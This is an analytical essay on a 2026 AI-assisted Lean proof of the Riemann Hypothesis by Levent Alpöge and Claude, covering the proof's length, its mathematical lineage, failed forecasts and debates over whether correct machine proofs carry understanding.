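On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page announcement and 175,187 files of Lean code, which he had produced with Claude. The code proves the hypothesis and a generalization that covers, for example, the primes ending in 7. Within hours, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof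 the next day. Two of the checkers they used come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof as long as standard set theory is sound.

The proof is therefore correct, but people disagree about what kind of reasoning produced it. Alpöge's announcement includes a timeline but no count of failed attempts, so the evidence must come from the finished proof and his account of the work.

### Does a vast proof mean a vast search?

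The proof's 17 million lines of code look like the result of brute-force search. Alpöge's announcement strengthened that impression by putting the written version at more than 250,000 pages. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) cited that figure as a sign that the proof was "hardly elegant". The next day Alpöge admitted that the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the real length was about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge expected most of it to prove unnecessary.

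Lean proofs are long partly because every result they use must be in the code. If a proof relies on a theory that Mathlib lacks, someone has to build it first. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, says that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds tools for it, many of them from well-established mathematics.

A theorem that a person proved can require just as much code. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995 in a 109-page paper that relied on a large body of earlier work. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines when it translated a proof of the theorem into Lean.

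Claude wrote both of these long proofs, and how it writes code seems to explain much of their length. Volunteers tried to shorten the Riemann proof by automatically deleting unused code, but Jay reports that this could remove only about 8 percent of it. Luke Sernau, his colleagues at Anthropic and Claude then rewrote the whole proof in two much shorter editions. The line counts below come from Jay, Anthropic and Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*.

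| Lean proof | Total lines |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original, November 20 | 17.5 million |
| Original after volunteers trimmed it, November 26 | 13.7 million |
| Readable edition, November 25 | 478,000 |
| Compact edition, November 25 | 113,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million |

Without comments and blank lines, the compact edition has about 76,000 lines, roughly 230 times fewer than the original. Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks and confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves exactly the same theorems. Jay estimates that a written version of the compact proof would fill fewer than 1,300 pages, assuming that the original filled 250,000. If the original filled 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310. The calculation is very rough, because the compact code probably packs more mathematics into each line.

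A short proof would not show that the system reasoned with ideas either. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is three formulas long, and we still don't know how Claude Fable 5 found it. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on the zeta function, does not find the shortened Riemann proof elegant. He also notes that the readable edition was still about 480,000 lines long after volunteers had made more than 2,000 further changes, though only two days had passed.

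### A map of the fields the proof uses

The range of mathematics in the proof is more informative than its length, because few people know all of that mathematics well. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of early reactions, includes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

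In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this breadth by comparing five proofs that exist in Lean, with Claude's help. The Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from work with AI. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture came from people.

Zador's program first grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. It then assigned each Lean file to a field, using the name of the file and the names of the results inside it. From this, Zador calculated two numbers for each proof:

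- **Fields covered.** If a proof's steps are spread evenly over two fields, it scores 2. If most of the steps are in one of the two, it scores between 1 and 2.
- **Links across fields.** This is the share of cases in which a step uses another step from a different field.

The Riemann proof ranked first on both measures. It spanned 12 fields, and 29 percent of its links crossed between fields. Zador compares the approach to that of the chess computer Deep Blue. He sees a proof as a path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and thinks only an AI trained on the literature of every field can search the whole tree.

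The map is a rough guide, as Zador acknowledges. He is not a mathematician, and he generated the whole map automatically. For two of the five proofs he had only the file names, which may reveal little about the mathematics in the files. The comparison may also be uneven. If Mathlib already contained most of the background for one of the human proofs, that background would not count toward the proof's breadth, whereas the Riemann code had to include a great deal of its own background.

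Even a perfect map would show only what the finished proof uses. A finished proof omits failed attempts, so two proofs could have identical maps even if one took a single attempt and the other took a million. The map is good evidence that Alpöge and Claude drew on wide knowledge, but it can't show how much they searched.

The literal comparison to Deep Blue also fails, because a long proof has far too many possible arguments to check, and Claude must have ignored almost all of them. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the event to Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance that a human would play the move at about 1 in 10,000, but its search rated the move highly. This comparison is closer because AlphaGo combined search with learned judgment.

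### An old argument in a new setting

Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969. Stepanov was working on a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis, for number systems with finitely many elements. In one such system, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock when they reach a prime *p*. If *x* and *y* can each be any number from 0 to *p* − 1, an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1 has about *p* solutions. Under the simpler hypothesis, the exact number differs from *p* by at most 2√*p*, so by at most 200 when *p* = 10,007.

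Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial that equals zero at every *x* that gives a solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so there can be at most 1,000 such values of *x*. But zeros can repeat, and each repeat counts toward the limit. For example, (x − 2)³ has a triple zero at 2, which counts as three. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold zero at each of these values, there can be at most 100 of them. Stepanov used this repetition, called multiplicity, to make his bound tight enough.

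We can detect a repeated zero of a polynomial by differentiating. For example, (x − 2)³ has the derivative 3(x − 2)², which is also zero at 2. Multiplicity is harder to detect in whole numbers because a number such as 12 has no useful derivative, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute.

Their substitute grew out of what Alpöge calls a toy setting, in which he had a new and surprisingly simple proof of a theorem Pierre Deligne published in 1980. The theorem extends the simpler hypothesis to a much wider class of sums. *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II* (Zhang, 2026) gives a readable five-page version of the proof. The important step concerns a sum of arrows in a plane, and we can illustrate it with arithmetic that wraps around at 101.

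There are about 10²⁰ ways to choose ten whole numbers, x₁ to x₁₀, each between 0 and 100. If we draw an arrow of length 1 for each choice, the sum of the arrows is about 10²⁰ long when they all point the same way, and about 10¹⁰ long when their directions are random. Zhang shows that if each arrow's direction depends on a chain of products, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₉x₁₀, the sum is at most about 10¹¹ long, even if we also turn or shrink the arrows according to the value of each number separately. With five unconnected pairs, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … + x₉x₁₀, the same reasoning shows only that the sum is at most 10¹⁵ long.

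The bound for Deligne's theorem is too large by a factor of about 2 with a chain of ten numbers, and by 0.7 percent with a chain of 1,000. Letting the chain grow without limit removes the excess and proves the theorem.

The Riemann proof also uses long chains, but of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. In the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that each lift imitates multiplicity. To control a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which is 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million.

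Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also asked what else the length could be. In Stepanov's method, the multiplicity is roughly the square root of the size of the number system, so a close analogy points to a length of √*X*. This is the most specific evidence that Claude carried a reason over from one setting to another. It would be more persuasive if we knew how many other suggestions Claude had made first.

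The chains are certainly in the code. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), links each part of the argument to the relevant Lean files and divides the proof into three steps:

1. The theta lifts and other tools give an upper limit, only slightly above √*x*, for certain sums over primes. The limit holds throughout long ranges, such as from 10,000 to a million, and such ranges occur arbitrarily far along the number line.
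2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would eventually push one of these sums over the limit, so there are no zeros there.
3. Any zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The difficulty is almost all in the first step. The other two use methods that mathematicians already understood well.

### Who had which ideas?

Alpöge says he chose the direction of the work. His timeline begins on October 6, when OpenAI released a large set of AI results. In one of them, he recognized Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He then saw how to combine two ideas from the toy setting, and guided the work to a similar situation for ordinary whole numbers. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". Claude also handled much of the theory of highly symmetric functions, a subject Alpöge says he has little mastery of. The timeline ends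 on November 16, less than six weeks later.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Marcus goes further and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. An attempt in August gives his claim some support. Claude worked on the hypothesis with only encouragement from a non-mathematician, and Anthropic reported that it could not resolve it. But that attempt was much shorter, and it came before OpenAI had published the argument that Alpöge started from. Nobody has shown that Claude would fail with the same starting point and more time.

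We should also be cautious about Alpöge's account in the other direction. He works for the company that makes Claude, he wrote the account within days of finishing, and he paraphrased a summary by Claude for the parts he knew least well.

In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) described Alpöge's role differently, using an analogy from Daniel Litt based on Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book. Persiflage wrote that Alpöge had found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf. When a reader objected, he agreed that the analogy wrongly suggested a lack of agency, and said he did not know how to judge the achievement.

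The library analogy also makes the task sound too easy. Almost every volume in a library of every possible book is gibberish, so picking out the one with the proof takes as much judgment as writing it. The same is true of Claude's part in the work. Saying that it found a proof that already existed in some abstract sense does not explain how it picked that proof out from all the other possible texts.

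### What people had learned from the proof by the end of November

Ten days after the release, mathematicians understood some of the material around the proof much better than its central argument. Zhang's note is the clearest success. Deligne's theorem had three earlier proofs, and Zhang turned a footnote in Alpöge's announcement and a rough AI-written account into a fourth that specialists can read. The new proof still uses a lot of standard theory and shares one well-known device with all three earlier proofs, but people can now use the idea about chains without relying on the Lean code.

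The first step of the Riemann proof is harder to explain. Rubinstein worked with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini on a 265-page guide for readers trained in classical number theory. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements but does not fully prove any of them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists later efforts, including Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, who states which steps he still takes on trust.

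McBurnett also reports that the company Axiom extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of other number systems. This is modest evidence that the idea is reusable, since Alpöge had predicted such an extension, and Axiom's result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has formalized in Lean or otherwise removed as assumptions.

Timothy Gowers measures a problem's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to solve it. He thought that a short list would be enough for the unit distance problem. Alpöge's announcement of the Riemann proof is already a list of hints, but experts could not make sense of it. One told Quanta Magazine, "It reads like it was written by an insane person." The hints were hurried and sometimes cryptic, so clearer ones might work better. Still, the experts' confusion suggests that the Riemann proof is a much bigger leap than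 the unit distance disproof.

It is unclear how much of that leap is a new idea. Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was still too long, broad and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas would be useful elsewhere. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, said, "we don’t even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such a result is not a full proof.

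A human manuscript can be readable without proving its result. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil announced a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI and said the draft was far from ready. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found that the whole argument rested on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

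### The forecasts that failed

Almost nobody expected the proof so soon. Mowshowitz reports that forecasts on the website Metaculus pointed to the 2040s in July and still pointed to 2035 just before the announcement. Williams notes that a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. That forecast covered several unsolved problems, including the Riemann hypothesis.

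Claude did no better when someone asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window. It answered 0.05 percent and said any estimate above 0.5 percent would be badly miscalibrated. It had not considered that the person might be asking because the proof already existed.

Terence Tao's forecast is the most useful to examine because he gave reasons for it. In March he said mathematicians were fairly sure that proving the hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. Zador reports that in October, five weeks before the proof, Tao said AI still could not make headway on the problem and that something beyond current AI was needed. He guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

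In his forecast, Tao claimed that proving the hypothesis needed something new and that current AI could not provide it. The proof shows that at least one of these claims is wrong for AI working with an expert, but not which one. Zador says that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. If it also needed no new connection, then Tao overestimated what the problem required, and the proof would be weaker evidence of original reasoning than people expected.

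Alternatively, linking Stepanov's argument to chains of theta lifts may be the kind of new connection Tao had in mind. If so, he was right about the problem but underestimated what AI could contribute. His doubts could then be correct only about what AI can do without an expert to choose the direction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one to watch. Forecasters therefore can't excuse a failed forecast here by saying that the problem was easier than it looked. We can usually suspect this when AI solves a famous problem, because nobody hears about the ones it fails to solve.

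## What is mathematical understanding, and can a correct proof come without it?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but no reader can yet explain all of it. Whether the system that found the proof understood it is a separate question, although people debating the issue often confuse the two.

An author's understanding of a proof and the understanding it gives readers can each exist without the other. A mathematician may understand her own proof perfectly but write it up so badly that nobody else can follow it. A student may copy out a clear proof that teaches his readers a great deal without understanding it himself. So a proof's readability doesn't show whether its author understood it.

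### What counts as understanding?

If we add the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, the total is always a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. We can prove this with algebra. The first total, 1, is 1². If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², the next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so the next total is a square too.

We can also prove it with dots. We start with one dot and put three more around two of its sides to make a 2 × 2 square. Five more dots around two sides of that square make a 3 × 3 square. Each L-shaped layer needs two more dots than the last, so the numbers of dots added are the odd numbers. Both proofs are correct, but many people feel that only the dots show them why the totals are squares.

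The Fields Medal-winning mathematician William Thurston argued in 1994 that mathematicians work to produce this kind of understanding, not theorems for their own sake. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote his example of people who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list. Thurston described this aim without defining it, and he conceded that it "may sound almost circular" to say that mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics.

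Philosophers have tried to define understanding more exactly, but an essay in Boston Review lists several recent definitions and remarks that no two of the philosophers agree. Jeremy Avigad defines understanding as a set of abilities that let someone reason successfully. By his definition, we would test whether people understand the sums of odd numbers by giving them a new task, such as adding the odd numbers from 11 to 99. Anyone who understands how the dots form squares can subtract a 5 × 5 square from a 50 × 50 one and get 2,475. Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Lea Morris focus on proofs, and say that understanding one means reconstructing the plan behind it, so we would test for it by asking what each step is for.

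A third group of accounts ties understanding to whether an idea is small enough to fit in your head. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. If someone tells him that 131 × 137 is four million, he knows without calculating that it is wrong, because the product of two odd numbers is odd. Zador, the neuroscientist who mapped the fields used in the Riemann proof, thinks the feeling of understanding comes from compression, meaning a theory small enough to run in your head. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, covers both the moon and a falling apple. A theory too big for anyone's head might predict just as well, but it wouldn't feel like understanding.

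In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues apply a similar idea to mathematics as a whole. They argue that the mathematics people value is a tiny part of all valid deductions, and that it stands out because definitions and theorems that build on one another can compress it. For example, writing a million as a row of strokes takes a million symbols, but with names for ten, a hundred and so on up to a million, we can write any number up to a million with at most 54 symbols. This works because the order of the strokes doesn't matter. In their model of strings where order does matter, even many more names save far less.

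If they are right, a proof that nobody understands may be one that nobody has compressed yet, or one that can't be compressed much. The Riemann code turned out to be much longer than it needed to be, but shortening code doesn't necessarily produce an idea that a person can grasp.

These accounts apply differently to machines. Avigad's is the easiest to apply, because it depends only on what a system can do. The compression account depends on how much the reasoner can hold in mind at once. A language model can take in hundreds of pages at once, so an argument far too big for a person might be small enough for a model.

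On all of these accounts, understanding a proof takes more than being able to follow every step. *Beyond World Models* (2025) considers a system that tracks the logical state of a proof and traces back through earlier states when someone asks why the conclusion holds. If asked why the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², it could cite the line *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². This answer is correct, but a system could give it without being able to add the odd numbers from 11 to 99.

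### Answers and solutions

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, make the most careful case that a correct proof may not be enough. They were responding to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and have since applied the same argument to the Riemann hypothesis. It has five steps:

1. "Proof" has two meanings. In the logical sense, a proof is a chain of valid deductions, which a machine can check without understanding any of it. In the intelligible sense, a proof gives people the ideas that make a claim true, in a form they can share, connect to what they know, and use again.
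2. Historically the two went together, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the main ideas.
3. AI can now separate them. A Lean proof can make a theorem certain without giving people the ideas.
4. Mathematicians pose problems because they want both. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to Navier–Stokes, explains that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".
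5. A logical proof alone is therefore an answer and not yet a solution.

An intelligible argument without a logical proof is not a solution either. De Toffoli and Duede take their example from Thurston. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that he had given incomplete proofs for one of his great insights, about three-dimensional spaces, and that such work could become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

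The last step depends partly on what counts as a "solution". Such a proof would satisfy someone who only wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The argument is also mainly about the people who receive a proof, and only its second step touches on whoever finds one. If no person could find such a proof without grasping its ideas, we need some reason to think that a machine could. De Toffoli and Duede show that people lack the ideas, but not that the system never had them.

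They also argue that an intelligible proof gives what De Toffoli and Duede call "non-testimonial" reasons for belief, meaning that in principle you can check the proof yourself without trusting anyone. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, has a similar worry in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority, and says he does not know that the results in OpenAI's October release of 722 papers are true until he has studied them.

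Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable. A correct proof may establish something dull or help nobody understand anything, and published proofs often contain mistakes but still introduce methods that other people use. They recall Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that can tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought this would doom mathematics, since people invent most of their concepts while looking for proofs. AI has given mathematicians more than Rav's oracle would, because they can study the proofs it produces.

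### A precedent from 1976

Any map can be colored with four colors so that no two neighboring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this with a computer, and their method is a good test of De Toffoli and Duede's argument.

Suppose some maps need five colors, and take the one with the fewest countries. Every map has a country with at most five neighbors. If this map has one with three or fewer, we can shrink that country away, color the smaller map with four colors, and put the country back. Its neighbors use at most three colors, leaving one for it, so the map didn't need five. Countries with four or five neighbors are harder. Alfred Kempe published a readable argument for them in 1879, and no one found the mistake until Percy Heawood did eleven years later.

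Appel and Haken kept the strategy but looked at larger groups of countries. *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026) explains that they reduced the theorem to calculations on 1,834 arrangements, which a program checked in about 1,200 hours of computing time. The mathematician Frank Bonsall objected that personal understanding is impossible "if part of the argument is hidden away in a box". Thurston thought that few people seriously doubted the theorem and that the controversy came from a desire to understand the proof. Mathematicians have since simplified the proof, and in 2005 they formalized it in Coq, a proof checker like Lean. According to Cook, though, no proof yet lets a reader see why four colors are enough.

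Mathematicians have been certain of the four-color theorem for fifty years without being satisfied by its proof, which is good evidence that a proof can establish a theorem without making it intelligible. But anyone can follow the plan of the four-color proof and see why checking the list of cases proves the theorem. Only the individual cases are opaque, so intelligibility comes in degrees. If a real solution must be intelligible in every detail, the 1976 proof left the four-color problem unsolved, which is an odd thing to say about a theorem. If a clear plan is enough, the Riemann proof may be closer to a solution than De Toffoli and Duede allow, since experts have begun to explain its outline.

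The precedent is less informative about the machine, because Appel and Haken supplied the ideas and their program went through the cases, so there was no reason to ask what the program understood. Duede and Davey agree, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, that Appel and Haken could gain mathematical knowledge from their program in much the same way as from a calculation by hand, because it automated human forms of reasoning. A language model is too opaque for people to gain knowledge from its output in that way, which is why a separate proof checker matters so much.

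Mathematicians had trouble checking some proofs before AI, too. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest possible, with help from a program of more than 100,000 lines. According to Boston Review, the referees "became exhausted and quit" after years of checking, and a leading journal published the proof anyway. Hales then led an eleven-year project to formalize it. An older example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up so many thousands of pages that most people who use it have to trust others that most of it is correct. Andrew Granville told Live Science that he suspects even some of the better-known human proofs have problems.

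De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians often trust one another, and reply that anyone could still go back and check the proof. But a patient person could also check a Lean proof line by line, so the important difference must be what the reader has learned by the end.

Shinichi Mochizuki claims to have proved the ABC conjecture, a statement about whole numbers with *a* + *b* = *c*, but other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand his papers. Cohn (2026), who has not studied them, assumes for the sake of argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that the proof is valid. He concludes that it would be a magnificent individual achievement but would still have had little impact. If the proof is valid, Mochizuki understands something that his readers don't, and their difficulty is no reason to think he reasons less well than they do.

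### Why an answer may not be worth much

Henry Cohn thinks that AI solutions create what programmers call technical debt in mathematics, meaning the later work that a shortcut makes necessary. The solutions are often cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation, and someone has to go through them carefully to get any use out of them. Human work often starts out just as messy, he says, but people try hard not to leave it that way. Mathematicians also get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it.

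Cohn values understanding for a practical reason, because people who lack it can't tell which question they need answered. He spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska solved, and he counts her solution as a gain for himself too because it opened up work he could contribute to, which an answer alone would not have done. Some answers need no explanation, though. *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* gives the example of √5 ≈ 2.2360679775, which people are happy to take from a computer and use.

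The mathematician David Bessis thinks we have misjudged which part of mathematics is hard. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he describes one of his best theorems, which was surprisingly easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding a language that made it easy to express. He later used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and it was that result that made his reputation.

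Bessis argues that this system worked because a person could rarely solve a famous problem without a new concept, so the solution was good evidence of one. He thinks that with AI, a solution is no longer good evidence of a new concept. A mathematician reads a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions. A model trained on nearly all of them can solve problems by connecting existing results, a reserve that Bessis calls the Overhang. For example, the invention he is proudest of turned out to be essentially the same as a construction in a distant branch of mathematics, and he suspects that a good language model could have noticed the resemblance before he knew where his work was going.

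This describes the unit distance disproof well, since it joined known tools that nobody had combined in that way. It fits the Unique Games proof less well, because that proof uses an unfamiliar code. Bessis's own story also suggests that finding a connection and forming a concept may not be so different, since a concept can feel like a stroke of genius even if it exists elsewhere under another name.

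Terence Tao lectured on the aims of mathematics at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) starts with the simple goal of solving as many problems as possible and repeatedly finds that it leaves something out. He ends with five stages: find a proof, verify it, explain it, have other mathematicians absorb it, and work it into the standard theory. In the last and slowest stage, a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

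Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no formula like the one for quadratics can solve every equation of degree five. Évariste Galois then showed that whether a particular equation has such a formula depends on its group, which records the symmetries among its solutions. A formula exists for x⁵ − 2 = 0 but not for x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that people have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra. Abel's proof was still correct, and nobody thinks its replacement means he didn't understand what he was doing.

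Tao proposes that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, and that we should regard a proof no human can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. He sets aside what AI can do and asks only what mathematicians should value if it can do a lot, so his proposals aren't evidence that AI lacks understanding.

Thurston's essay is more than thirty years old, which largely answers the suspicion that mathematicians began to value understanding only when machines began to beat them at proving theorems. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, gives another answer, arguing that part of a mathematician's job is to change what counts as an achievement. Theorems matter because people decide they do, so mathematicians can reasonably value them less once machines can prove them, just as appraisers would mark down gold if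 someone found a way to make it. That seems right about value, but valuing proofs less doesn't change how well the system that found them can reason.

### Can people get the ideas out?

Bessis expects machines to eventually overtake people at making sense of mathematics, including turning a one-off formal proof into clean, general, reusable theory. In April he thought current models could do almost none of this. His example was a company's 200,000-line Lean version of Viazovska's theorems, which was not in the main library because nobody could build on it. Anthropic's staff and Claude have since shortened a far longer proof, but most of its central argument still has no readable explanation.

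Sometimes a model will produce a more readable proof if someone asks for one. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's account on the social network Mathstodon, quotes a complaint that most of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read even for experts. The person complaining mentions someone who asked Claude for a better version of the Unique Games proof and got one, and wonders why OpenAI didn't do the same. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) suggests an answer. Provers are trained mainly to satisfy a checker, which accepts unreadable proofs as readily as clear ones. If that is the cause, we can learn from unreadable proofs what developers reward, but little about whether the models could explain themselves.

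Intelligibility also depends on the reader. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports that AI tends to build arguments from basic facts where people would cite a later, well-known theorem, and that the difference grows as the statements get more complex. This partly explains why AI proofs seem unintuitive to mathematicians, but it also makes the style somewhat predictable, so people can get used to it. Tao recalls struggling as a young man with Jean Bourgain's papers and covering one with frustrated notes. Once he understood how Bourgain thought, he began to seek the papers out. He also worries that AI writing may become too smooth, because the awkward passages in a human proof show readers where the difficulty is.

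A formal proof can also help readers understand a written one. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) linked each step of a written proof to its Lean version, so that readers could try the step on concrete examples and see what it depended on. In a laboratory study, an instructor preferred the descriptions these readers wrote to those written by readers who had used a chatbot.

People have already drawn readable arguments from AI output. vzocca notes in *A Discovery by Accident?* that Will Sawin reworked the AI's unit distance construction to make its result more precise. Zhang's five-page proof of Deligne's theorem and Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample are other examples. Litt (2026) argues in *A beginning for mathematics* that human understanding can deepen even as new results depend on it less, although he thinks understanding could also stall if universities don't adapt.

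These successes mostly involve shorter, more self-contained results. They show that the AI's proofs contained ideas people could extract, which would be surprising if the proofs were just long strings of moves that happened to work. But they don't show whether the system could have picked out those ideas itself.

### Asking models to explain their own proofs

A few researchers have tested the quality of models' proofs as well as their correctness. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) ranks models on five measures of quality, including how concise a proof is, how little calculation it needs and how easy it is to follow. The three most accurate models took first place on four of the five. Across all the models, though, most measures correlated only weakly with accuracy, between 0.2 and 0.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote proofs 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. Finding a proof and presenting it well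 seem to be separate skills in models, as they are in people.

Results are similar on harder problems. For the second round of First Proof, a project Tao describes, mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but never put online. Experts refereed solutions from four AI systems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed only minor revisions or none. The systems used models available in May, so today's should do better.

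A good write-up is still limited evidence that a model understands its proof. Models learn to explain from human explanations, and Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition after using a different method. By Avigad's standard, we would learn more by changing the theorem slightly and asking the model to repair its proof, or by asking which assumption it could drop, because a person who had only memorized the proof would have trouble with either task.

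*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes Peter Sarnak's much more demanding "AlphaZero Test", in which a prover would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. The conjecture is about the coefficients we get by multiplying out q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴ and so on forever. The coefficient of q² is −24, and that of q³ is 252. The conjecture is that for every prime *p*, the coefficient of q^p is at most 2p^(11/2) in absolute value, a bound of about 842 when *p* is 3. Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s using a large body of modern geometry.

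The test would be hard to run on a language model, because someone would have to remove that geometry, and every hint of it, from the training data. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* discusses a prediction that provers will fail on most theorems whose known proofs depend on theories of this kind. If a prover passed by inventing its own concepts, that would be strong evidence of understanding. But it might pass with a huge elementary calculation. Mathematicians would then have to accept that the theorem can be proved without the theory, though they would still want the theory in order to understand why the theorem is true.

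## What does output alone tell us about mathematical ability?

For most of the proofs AI produced in 2026, the public has the finished mathematics but little record of the work behind it. Philosophers were arguing about how much we can infer from output long before these proofs existed. Much of that argument concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that would pass the test with no intelligence at all.

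The machine's programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine how one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would respond. The list is enormous but finite, because nobody can type more than a certain number of letters in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge responds, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it continues this way until the conversation ends.

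This machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. This rules out only some processes, such as looking up stored replies. He doesn't think the process has to be human, and he says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

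Block makes the same point with a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's move in his game against the second, then copies the second's reply in his game against the first. His moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters are really playing each other.

### Why the size of the table matters

Block's machine could never exist. By one estimate he discusses, it would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations to pass an hour-long test, far more than there are particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated the longest test such a machine could pass. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information a word, a conversation carries about 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.

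Shieber then generously assumed that the machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, a space about 10⁻³⁵ meters across. A larger table holds more conversations, but signals take longer to cross it. Even at that storage density, the machine would run out of replies after about 27 seconds. With a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimeter, a table stretching a mile in every direction would last less than 6 seconds.

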